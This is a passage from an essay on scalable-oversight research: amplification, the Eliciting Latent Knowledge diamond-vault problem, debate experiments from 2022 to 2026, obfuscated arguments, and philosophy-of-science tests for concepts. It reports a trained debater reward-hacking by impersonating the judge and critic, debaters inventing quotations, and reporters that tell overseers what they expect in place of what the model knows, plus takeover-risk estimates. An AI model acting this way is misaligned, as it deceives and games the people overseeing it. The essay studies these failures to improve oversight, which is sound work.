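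The disagreement became clearer, although nobody won it. In 2018, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether thinking can be decomposed. By 2022, the participants could distinguish three claims: that a team can do better than one person, that it can do so even when no member sees much of the problem, and that every part of alignment is suitable for such a team. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others, as Wentworth did.

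Researchers disagreed about what evidence would settle whether amplification works. Ought had chosen particularly hard tasks, so defenders could argue that its failures were weak evidence against amplification. One defender accepted that amplification might work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people, for example by having participants with little time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they hadn't read. If so, experiments like Ought's can support the method but can hardly refute it.

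### From universality to inaccessible information

Wentworth says that in 2019 he asked Christiano what he would do if Ought's experiments failed, and Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. By 2022 Christiano had largely done so. In that research, he returned to his answer to Yudkowsky that a smarter overseer would look into an agent's reasoning.

Barnes and Christiano explained why an overseer should know what the model knows. If a misaligned model knows that its plan will have an effect people would dislike, an overseer with the same knowledge would see the effect coming and could train the model not to make such plans. They admitted that it was vague to require a model to tell us honestly everything it knows. More definitely, they required a model that recommends a plan because of its consequences to say what those consequences are. But where people can't check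 the answer, training is likely to reward whatever sounds plausible to them.

Christiano had already tried to define the overseer's side of this in 2019, under the name ascription universality. A neural network consists of numbers, and his definition tries to avoid having to decide which of them count as beliefs. Roughly, an overseer is universal if, for any simpler computation and any reasonable way of reading beliefs off it, we would learn nothing more from those beliefs after hearing the overseer's answer.

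Suppose an overseer examines a weather program and says there is a 30% chance of rain. If we find a pattern inside the program that seems to mean 80%, and this makes us expect rain, the overseer has missed information in the program. If the overseer has already taken the pattern into account and can explain why it is misleading, we stay at 30%. The definition makes the goal much clearer, but it relies on our judgement about what would change our minds, and it gives no method for building an overseer that meets it.

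Christiano's 2020 essay *Inaccessible Information* shifted the focus from the overseer to the model. Suppose a model predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can train it to do this well because they can check its predictions against what she says. To make its predictions, the model may represent what Alice is thinking. Nobody can check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?" in the same way, so the model could use that information very well without ever learning to report it. Christiano called such information inaccessible. The essay distinguishes between a model having information and our being able to train it to tell us that information, which the phrase "an overseer who knows everything the model knows" had conflated.

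### The diamond and the camera

The Alignment Research Center turned this into a definite problem in December 2021. In its report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI that controls the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed series of actions, given the camera's current view. People watch the predicted video and choose actions after which the diamond still appears to be there.

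A thief could put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft and the screen accurately, since predicting the video depends on both. But the video would show a diamond, so people would approve the actions that let the thief in.

The obvious remedy is to train another part of the AI, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases where they know the answer, but at least two very different reporters could answer all of those cases correctly. One translates the information in the predictor's internal activity into plain language, while the other works out what a person would conclude from the video and says that.

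| What happens | Video shows | A reporter that says what the predictor knows | A reporter that says what a person would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes the diamond openly | Empty stand | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and puts up a screen | Diamond | It is gone | It is there |

Training examples like the top two rows don't distinguish between the reporters. Adding examples like the bottom row helps only if people notice the screen. If they are fooled and mark the diamond as present, training penalises the truthful reporter.

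With amplification, a team of people and AI assistants could notice the screen and label the example correctly, so training would select against the reporter that imitates an unaided person. But a reporter could instead learn to imitate the assisted team. It would then give wrong answers whenever the predictor had detected a subtler trick that the team could not work out. The report argues that this could happen because training may find useful concepts faster than people can discover them by research, even with AI assistance.

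Making the reporter as simple as possible does not obviously help either. If the predictor represents the world in concepts very unlike ours, translating them may be more complicated than imitating a person. The report examines many training methods this way, looking for a possible case in which each would produce the wrong reporter.

Amplification had left this problem vague because its defenders usually asked whether the team could reason its way to the right answer. The vault example separates that question from whether the model's own answer reflects what it knows. A team could be excellent at splitting up problems and still train a reporter that only repeats the team's conclusions. Researchers can also test a proposed solution by asking why training would favour the translator when both reporters score equally well. The problem and the test also apply to methods that don't use a tree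 of questions. For example, Anthropic's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text could produce plausible descriptions that do not match what the model is doing.

The report could not define "know". It concentrated on questions with an unambiguous answer, where we would feel confident saying that the predictor knew the diamond was gone. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect synthetic copy, whether it is still there depends on what the owner meant by "the diamond", and the predictor may have no concept that matches.

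It is also unclear where to look for the knowledge. In a written discussion in December 2022, Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, pointed out that a model may do much of its thinking with outside tools, even pencil and paper. Christiano agreed in principle that a model and its tools could deliberately disempower everyone without the model representing that fact internally. Even a perfect translation of the model's internal activity would then not reveal it. He still thought the narrower problem was important. He said his own work was about cases where the part of an AI that makes plans implicitly understands something that the part answering questions about those plans doesn't use.

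### What Christiano expects now

Christiano was previously head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much.

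Christiano does not describe amplification, or any other method, as the answer. In Patel's summary, the hope is that once better graders are no longer enough, AI systems will solve alignment while they are rapidly improving each other. Christiano also wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Without that protection, they might be unable to slow down even if they noticed their models going wrong, and he doubts that their risk assessment is good enough for them to notice.

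If AI systems do propose a solution, people will have to decide whether to trust it. An AI might know of a flaw in its proposal that no reviewer would find, and whether it would tell them is the same question as in the diamond example.

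## Whether the experiments test the concepts

Researchers have run debate experiments almost every year since 2022, first with people and then mostly with language models. The coin example from formal logic proves that being able to check every step of an argument is different from being able to find the flawed step, so no experiment could show that they are the same. An experiment could still show that the difference rarely matters, that dishonest debaters don't learn to exploit it, or that honest debaters usually have a stable argument to use.

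An experiment would count against the idea of obfuscated arguments if the honest side won nearly every time on questions where the honest debater can tell that the opponent's conclusion is wrong but can't find the faulty step. There must also be no quick way to show the judge that the conclusion is false, or the honest debater would use that. Such a result would mean that Barnes and Christiano were too worried in 2020. Hardly any experiment has used such questions, so most results, good or bad, provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Several experiments do test the older claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

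### Stories the judge has not read

Researchers can't score a debate about a question that nobody can answer, so they test whether debate can raise a non-expert to the level of an expert. Julian Michael, the speaker in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, described the usual version of this test, in which the expert has read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the non-expert judge has not.

The first results were negative. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others had people who knew a story write arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a hard question about it. People who had not read the whole story then chose between the answers. Neither the arguments nor a second round of counterarguments made these judges more accurate. They did improve when they saw passages selected from the story without any arguments, so they apparently needed the text.

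Michael and others at New York University got a positive result the following year with stronger debaters and longer exchanges. They hired half of the university's debate team and let the debaters show the judge verified quotations. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

The judge can't read the story, but it is short enough for the debaters to know it well. If Bob lies about the plot, Alice usually knows which passage contradicts him and can quote it, so he can't hide a flaw in his argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) acknowledges that on some questions the best strategies might produce arguments too complex for the judge, leading to a stalemate, but its experiment could not show how often that happens.

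Akbir Khan and others repeated the test with AI debaters in 2024. AI judges who saw a debate answered 76% of questions correctly and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This supports the claim about lying, because the result could have gone the other way. However, Michael pointed out a problem with the consultancy figures, which is that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right in 90% of the cases where the consultant is honest and 10% of the others, which is no better than chance, so almost any method would look good in comparison.

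Michael's group dealt with this problem in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The team, led by Samuel Arnesen, trained a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters instead of only prompting them. Debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. But the questions were again about a story hidden from the judge.

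These debates also lack the tree of claims, split into smaller claims, in which obfuscated arguments arise. If debaters don't have to commit to a set of smaller claims, a dishonest debater cannot hide a flaw in one of them. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), Ansh Radhakrishnan noted that the debates under study dropped this tree, and that some questions might be impossible to resolve without it. Short speeches don't prevent obfuscated arguments, since the debaters in the 2020 experiments with human players had only a few hundred characters.

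### Tasks the judge can see

Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, including mathematics, coding and logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and weaker models judged. Debate beat consultancy, but when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't reliably beat a judge that answered the question alone. Much of the benefit in the earlier studies therefore probably came from the quotations.

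In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when debate helps a judge who can see the whole task. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, and a second copy of it said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. Neither copy had to defend an answer it thought was false. The tests used 976 programming problems, 120 puzzles and five debater-judge pairs.

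Debate raised the scores of three of the five pairs by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy and made no measurable difference to the other two. The score weighs right and wrong solutions equally. In the two pairs that didn't improve, the critic was no better than the judge at telling whether a solution was right, so it could add little. The judges also did less checking of their own. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did its own verification in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, it often summarised the disagreement instead of settling it, and did its own verification in only 16–31%.

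This is a problem for the theory, because the theorems assume that the judge gets the last small claim right. Most of the discussion since 2018 has been about whether that claim is small enough. But a judge who is able to check a claim can apparently fail to do so because somebody else has already given an opinion. The paper warns that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

They also found that rebuttals made little difference. The judge reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it saw the full debate or only the opening statements. In the complexity results, debate gets its extra power from having many rounds, so this finding would be evidence against them only if the tasks needed many rounds. A critic who finds an input on which a program gives the wrong output needs no further rounds to win.

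For the same reason, these tasks could not have revealed obfuscated arguments. Elasky and colleagues write that the concern doesn't directly apply to their format because it assumes one argument and one rebuttal. That describes the problem poorly, since it arises from splitting claims repeatedly. They are right that the concern doesn't apply, but the better reason is that a critic can prove a program wrong with a failing input, without locating the bug, while an obfuscated argument leaves the critic no shortcut of this kind.

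### Training models to debate

Most of these experiments prompted existing models and measured how well the judge did. But debate is supposed to be a training method, and a dishonest debater may need training to find the most effective tricks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were right and was not trained. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

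In the baseline, a model called Alice wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favor. Alice's scores kept rising while its answers got worse. It had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting the scorer's mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's answers contained passages that impersonated the judge or Alice's critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

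In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution and earned whatever votes Alice lost. The judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer than in the baseline. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when the team trained her on the true answers, and it stayed near that peak. This stability matters more than the higher peak, because people who don't know the answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of the delay before hacking could have come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions.

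In early runs, the result counted against the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. When Bob could write as much as he liked, he wrote at length and won almost every time. Alice solved well over half of the problems, so he must have been beating many correct solutions. A limit of 50 to 150 words on his criticism fixed this, so the claim held for this judge only after somebody changed the rules. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Alice also had no chance to reply in these runs.

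The team weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, letting Alice reply did help, bringing her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the stronger judge. The debates were of poor quality, with Bob inventing quotations and claiming that Alice had misread the question, and Alice answering in capital letters.

None of this required a flaw that neither side could find. Alice wrote out her whole solution and Bob could read every line, so the set-up resembles doubly-efficient debate. Mathematical proofs are fragile, but they are manageable when they are short.

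One of their smaller experiments came closer to the concept. The team gave Bob the true answers during training. He learned well when rewarded for saying whether Alice was right, but very slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Being able to tell that an answer was wrong was therefore not enough to win, and an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position. But the researchers suspected that the judge was too stubborn or too noisy, and they did not report whether Bob could tell which step was wrong. Asking him to name the step, and checking his reply, would show whether he couldn't find the flaw or couldn't explain it.

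Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a similar experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026, in which answers improved but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Wells's team used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve. The two teams got opposite results on reward hacking from much the same game, so neither result should be assumed to hold for new tasks without further tests.

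Only Guan and Hou (2026) seem to have tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol that theorists designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. *When Debate Fails*, their paper, used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and, again, questions about stories. A stronger model acted as the judge.

The models learned hardly anything. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50% even though it was given the story. The prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into behaviour that training can find, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence doesn't support the second conclusion. They list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes,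 and their largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. They also say the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their measurements show the prover barely changed.

They admit that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. The failure is still a small warning about the first step of the safety case sketch, which assumes that debaters reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't test what happens once they do.

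### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people accept arguments for what they already believe. The NYU study could not address this worry because its judges started with no strong opinion, but two later studies did address it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and others, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID and the climate. A single consultant helped AI judges more than debate did when the consultant argued for the truth, but did much more damage when it didn't. Debate was more consistent, although the order in which the debaters spoke affected GPT-4o's verdicts.

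In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life and the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

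The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. This is encouraging, but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that only left them guessing would have produced about half of the gain. The percentages match 38 and 53 right answers out of 92, and 92 random guesses would include at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The experiment is better evidence that debate weakens false beliefs than that it leads people to the truth.

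Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the data are no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

Groups did somewhat better. When several people judged independently and the researchers weighted their votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority changed their answers more often if they had been right than wrong. AI judges generally gained little. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

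These facts are useful for anyone choosing judges, and the theory barely covers them because its judge is a computer program without opinions. But an obfuscated argument can't arise in 600 words about supersonic aircraft when claims aren't split.

### What a better test would need

In the 2025 discussion under his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". An underpowered experiment is one that would probably miss a real effect. Irving added that this had kept people from studying the details. He wanted more experiments with human participants and new datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

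A study could easily miss obfuscated arguments, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose judges are right in 90% of ordinary debates, but one debate in twenty contains an obfuscated argument that reduces them to guessing. They will then be right 88% of the time overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,800 debates from this mix and another 3,800 ordinary ones. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human decisions across all their experiments.

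Barnes wanted to solve this problem with well-trained, well-informed judges who engage deeply, rather than with more debates. If researchers aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, Barnes argued, they need many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Barnes preferred a much higher standard, that the debate produce the right answer "with very high reliability". Irving agreed, and said this standard had set Barnes's own experiments apart from some of the later ones.

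When the standard is high, it is much easier to show that a protocol fails than that it passes. If a protocol is supposed to be right 99% of the time, the chance of three wrong verdicts in 30 debates is about 1 in 300, so 30 careful debates could be enough to reject it. Researchers can also study each failure to find out whether the honest debater knew where the flaw was. But a protocol that is right only 90% of the time will get through 30 debates without a mistake about once in 24 attempts, and it takes around 300 correct verdicts in a row to be reasonably sure that the true figure is at least 99%. None of the accuracy figures from 2023 to 2026 comes close to 99%.

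Whether an experiment tests the concepts also depends on what it measures. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir and others, 2025) objects that the existing debate experiments don't generalise to other oversight methods, and proposes measuring how much better a method rewards an agent for telling the truth than for deceiving. This measure is closer to what the theorems are about than judge accuracy is, since accuracy can rise because the debaters supplied some missing facts. Under the proposed measure, an obfuscated argument would show up directly as a liar earning as much as an honest debater.

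Pfau proposed a "proof advice" dataset for debates about which theorems a hidden textbook proof uses. These debates would test a different part of the theory, namely whether honest debaters can find stable arguments for things they know, which is the main open question about completeness. A dishonest debater can describe another correct proof, so checking the mathematics won't show which debater is honest. Pfau saw this as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. Like the story experiments, the dataset hides a text, and it would become another test of access to information if the debaters could quote from the proof. Both debaters also know the answer, so neither has to search for a hidden flaw.

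Another dataset, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), could help researchers study the flaws themselves, because it contains solutions with annotated errors. It describes earlier oversight tasks as arguably unrepresentative of the problems that will need oversight. Researchers could ask a model whether each solution is wrong and, separately, where it goes wrong, without running a debate. If the model can often tell that a solution is wrong but not where, it is in the position that obfuscated arguments exploit. But annotators can mark only the errors they found, so the hardest cases would be missing.

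A full test would compare two kinds of debate. In half of the debates, the honest debater would know that the conclusion is false and could find the bad step. In the other half, the debater would know that the conclusion is false but couldn't find the step, as with a large number that a quick calculation shows is not prime but that nobody can factor. The dishonest debater would split claims in the same way in both halves, and the judge would have to be unable to follow the quick calculation. If honest debaters won about as often in both halves, obfuscated arguments would matter less than Barnes and Christiano feared. If they won reliably only when they could find the step, the result would support the concept. Training the dishonest debater would show whether models learn to make obfuscated arguments on their own.

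Neither an experiment of this kind nor Pfau's dataset seems to have appeared by December 2026. Guan and Hou plan to test debates with deep trees and hidden flaws, but this is the last stage of their programme, and the models first have to learn the game.

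## How to tell clarification from theory that cannot fail

Nobody has run an experiment that could show whether obfuscated arguments matter in practice. The claim that debate research cleared up a confusion therefore rests mainly on definitions, examples and theorems, which are hard to dispute. Defenders can already count every experimental result as a success, and no result could show that a definition is false. Philosophers of science have long tried to distinguish progress from theory that merely avoids refutation. Their answers suggest five tests that a concept from debate or amplification research could fail.

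### Why definitions escape Popper's test

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives his example of two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and one who jumps in to save a child. A follower of Freud could explain the first man by a repressed desire, and the second by the same desire turned to a good purpose. A theory that explains both actions could not have predicted either. Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity, however, made different predictions about how far the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars. Arthur Eddington's measurement of the shift during a 1919 eclipse therefore had to conflict with at least one of them.

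The definition of an obfuscated argument makes no prediction that examining arguments could refute. If there were no obfuscated arguments, the definition would be useless but not false. Popper thought untestable ideas were often useful and that some, such as Copernicus's model of the solar system, became testable later, so he would not have called the definition meaningless. But the lack of a refutation is not evidence for the definition.

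Claims that use a definition can be false. For example, Barnes and Christiano claimed that dishonest debaters can often construct obfuscated arguments, and that judges can't easily tell these from honest ones. Popper would ask debate researchers to write down which claims they need each definition for and what would refute those claims.

Popper would also look at how researchers respond to failure. When astronomers found that Uranus was straying from its predicted path, they kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Popper approved because the extra assumption led to a new prediction that could have failed. He thought Marxists had explained away their failed predictions without making new ones.

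Debate researchers have often repaired their game after a failure. Cross-examination is the kind of repair Popper approved of, because it can be tested. It implies that a debater who relies on an ambiguous word will contradict himself when the other side questions an earlier copy of him, and anyone can check the transcripts for this. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues put on the critic is harder to classify. If they only kept adjusting it until honest solutions started to win, it explains nothing. It would be a better repair if someone used it to predict, say, that weaker judges need tighter limits, and then tested the prediction.

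### Carnap on better concepts

Popper's contemporary Rudolf Carnap had standards for judging definitions directly. He called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, he wanted the new concept to be exact, similar enough to the old one to do its job, fruitful in further theorising, and as simple as the other aims allow. All four are matters of degree. The new concept may contradict ordinary usage if that is useful. For example, people used to call whales fish, but biologists found it more useful to exclude them.

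Carnap's work on confirmation is a good example of deconfusion. Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible rules about when evidence "confirms" a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap noticed that some of the rules were about evidence that makes a hypothesis likely, and others were about evidence that makes it more likely than before. If a medical test raises the chance that you have a rare disease from 1% to 10%, the result confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not the first. The paradox disappears once you separate the two meanings. Carnap still mixed them up in parts of the first edition of his book.

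Carnap also observed that scientific concepts tend to develop from a category ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number (temperature). Stability has developed similarly. Theorists began with the idea that an argument should not depend on tiny changes in probability, and can now give a number, ρ, for how much an argument magnifies errors.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that people who replace a concept "change the subject" instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so they disappear when people speak more precisely. This is a good reply for confirmation, but Strawson's objection is more serious for debate theory. When theorists replace a tired and prejudiced judge with a program that always gets the last question right, they leave out the judge's prejudices without showing that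 those prejudices were only a confusion.

### Lakatos and Laudan on progress

Imre Lakatos judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme's supporters protect its central claims and adjust the surrounding assumptions when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something surprising and some of these predictions come true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover, so his standard can't be used to rule one out permanently.

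The debate programme's core claim is that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Its supporters also expect a debater to do better by practising against an opponent who keeps improving. *debate with self play best of n optimization* tested something close to this on programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini debated before weaker judges. Instead of training the debaters, the researchers had them generate several responses and kept the best. Where this selection led to answers that fooled the judge, adding rounds of debate helped, as the theory suggests. But improving only the side that proposed answers worked about as well as improving both sides. This is one success and one failure for the programme, though training could still give a different result.

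Debate theory is mostly mathematics, so Lakatos's book about mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, may be more relevant. It follows attempts to prove that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame made of flat faces can have 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0. You could save the formula by saying that a picture frame isn't a proper solid, which Lakatos called "monster-barring". You learn more by finding the step in the proof that fails for the frame and making it a condition of the theorem. You then know that the formula needs a solid without a tunnel through it, and why.

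Barnes and Christiano handled their counterexample in the more informative way. When debates about physics did not go as the theorems suggested, they traced the problem to the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, and asked what debate could do without that assumption. A stability condition can also be informative, because it specifies where a guarantee applies. But it would be monster-barring for a defender to call every question on which debate failed "unstable" without measuring its stability.

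Larry Laudan gave conceptual work more credit than Popper or Lakatos did. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he distinguished empirical problems, which are facts that a theory should explain, from conceptual problems, such as vague terms, contradictions and conflicts with other well-supported theories. He counted solving a conceptual problem as progress even if it led to no new prediction, but he counted any new conceptual problems against a theory. Godfrey-Smith (2020, *Lecture 14*) considers Laudan's views fairly similar to Lakatos's but prefers Laudan's.

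Laudan would ask debate researchers which conceptual problems they have solved and which they have created. In 2018, they wanted to supervise real AI systems but had theorems only about debaters with unlimited computing power. Later work largely removed this conflict but created the problem of how to tell whether a real argument is stable. Laudan also distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. It can be reasonable to work on a young theory without enough evidence to believe it, if it is solving problems quickly.

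### Five tests for a concept

These philosophers mostly had established sciences in mind, but their standards suggest five questions to ask about a concept from oversight research:

1. Did somebody withdraw a belief that they had stated?
2. Does the concept rule anything out?
3. Can people state it precisely without losing the point?
4. Do people who reject the technique use the concept?
5. Do independent users sort new cases alike?

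If someone withdraws a belief, outsiders can compare what they wrote before and after. But this test favours people who were overconfident. Irving had pointed out the general problem behind obfuscated arguments years before 2020, so he had less to withdraw, though he may have understood the problem just as well. People also give up beliefs for other reasons, as MIRI's leaders did when they expected to run out of time. A withdrawal is good evidence of clarification only if the new concept explains what was wrong with the old belief.

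Asking what a concept rules out is closest to Popper's own test. Shimi claims that deconfusion is "more falsifiable than most formal fundamental research" because it makes vague intuitions concrete and always has an application. He has a point, because a correct theorem remains correct even if it is useless, while a concept meant to help reviewers can clearly fail to help them. But because Shimi counts even curiosity as an application, his claim is convincing only when researchers say in advance what would count as failure. A concept can also easily rule out something that nobody believed, so the test should count only mistakes that someone was tempted to make.

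Precision is easier to check than whether the point has survived, as the theorists found with their first definition of stability.

A new theorem is also weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be. Willison (2026) quotes a man who had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a problem about routes through networks, before an OpenAI release included a proof. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing. In another post, *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Researchers could now produce many theorems about stability without understanding it any better, and they would still have to find out whether their definition of stability applies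 to the arguments people care about.

If people who reject a technique still use one of its concepts, the concept is probably useful for more than defending the technique. Their use of it counts for little if they use it only to attack the technique, since critics have to refer to what they are criticizing. Vague ideas can also spread widely. For example, many people who think Freud's theories are unscientific still talk about repressed anger. And a good concept may go unused because few people have heard of it.

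### Two researchers and twenty arguments

To find out whether independent users sort cases alike, you could give two researchers the same arguments and have them decide separately which are obfuscated. Suppose they sort 20 arguments, with these invented results:

| | B says obfuscated | B says not obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| A says obfuscated | 8 | 2 |
| A says not obfuscated | 2 | 8 |

They agree on 16 of the 20 arguments, or 80%. But each of them calls half of the arguments obfuscated, so they would agree about half the time even if they were tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

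kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These researchers' kappa of 0.6 means they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

The correction matters when one category is rare. Suppose each researcher had called only two arguments obfuscated, and they had picked different ones. They would still agree on 16 out of 20, the same 80% as before, without agreeing on a single example of an obfuscated argument. But they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa would be about −0.1.

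Twenty arguments are also too few to measure agreement precisely. With a kappa of 0.6, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.95, which includes both poor and excellent agreement. With 200 arguments, it would run from about 0.5 to 0.7.

Even perfect agreement might not mean much. If both researchers called every argument with more than 50 steps obfuscated, kappa would be 1, but they would only be measuring length. The sample should therefore include long honest arguments and short dishonest ones. The researchers also need to know whether the debaters could find the flaw, because the argument itself doesn't show this. Otherwise, they may share a concept and still disagree because they guess differently about what the debaters knew.

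### How four concepts do

In the table below, "doubtful" means people's descriptions of a concept suggest they would sort cases differently, but nobody has tested this. "No evidence" means there is no clear record either way.

| Test | Obfuscated arguments | Stability | Splitting up problems | What a model knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody withdrew a stated belief | Yes | Partly | Partly | No evidence |
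| It rules something out | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| It is precise without losing the point | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| People who reject the technique use it | No evidence | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Independent users sort cases alike | Doubtful | Doubtful | No evidence | No evidence |

#### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano made the clearest withdrawal when they gave up their hope of verifying arguments of any size. The concept of obfuscated arguments explains what was wrong with that hope. It also shows that someone who can check every step of an argument may still be unable to find the wrong one. This happens outside debate too, and Barnes and Christiano point out that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

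The concept is only partly precise. The coin example is exact, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) uses complexity theory to explain why such large arguments arise. An AI may be able to check a short calculation whose human-readable version is far longer. If the human version's length were the cube of the AI's, for example, 100,000 steps would become a million billion. But the original concept also depends on how suspicious an argument looks, which nobody seems to have formalised. When a commenter summarised the concept as a flawed argument that doesn't immediately look suspect, the reply was that it only has to look fine to the judge.

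About 60 later posts and comments link to Barnes and Christiano's write-up, including an overview of research on controlling untrusted AI and a list of uses for tools that detect deception. But a link shows only that the writer had heard of the idea. There is no clear case of someone who rejects debate using the idea to change how they check an AI's work. After six years, the lack of one is weak evidence that the idea has not been very useful to people who reject debate, though they may have used it without saying so.

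Independent users might well disagree about which arguments are obfuscated. Guan and Hou describe the problem as a flaw hidden in a subclaim that is easy to produce but extremely hard to refute. Suppose a company's accounts contain one wrong sum somewhere in 100,000 pages. Any single page is easy to check, so Guan and Hou's description would not cover an argument that relies on these accounts. For Barnes and Christiano, the same argument could be a clear example if neither debater has time to find the page. Guan and Hou also list testing whether a number is prime as an intractable subclaim, but computers can do this quickly. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest debater relies on such a test.

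#### Stability

Stability only partly counts as a case of a withdrawn claim. The theorists replaced their first definition after other researchers found the error, but they were correcting their own theorem, not a widely held belief. Pfau's guess that most people had misunderstood obfuscated arguments would be better evidence if some of those people had said they had.

The concept clearly rules something out, because Li and colleagues proved that, under their model of human judgement, no protocol can efficiently handle sufficiently unstable arguments. The corrected definition is also precise, and it keeps the original idea that small errors should not overturn a conclusion. Chen and colleagues rely on much the same property to supervise a single AI without a debate, so the property is useful beyond the original technique. This earns only partial credit because they are theorists working on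 a closely related problem, and they do not necessarily reject debate just because one of their methods avoids it.

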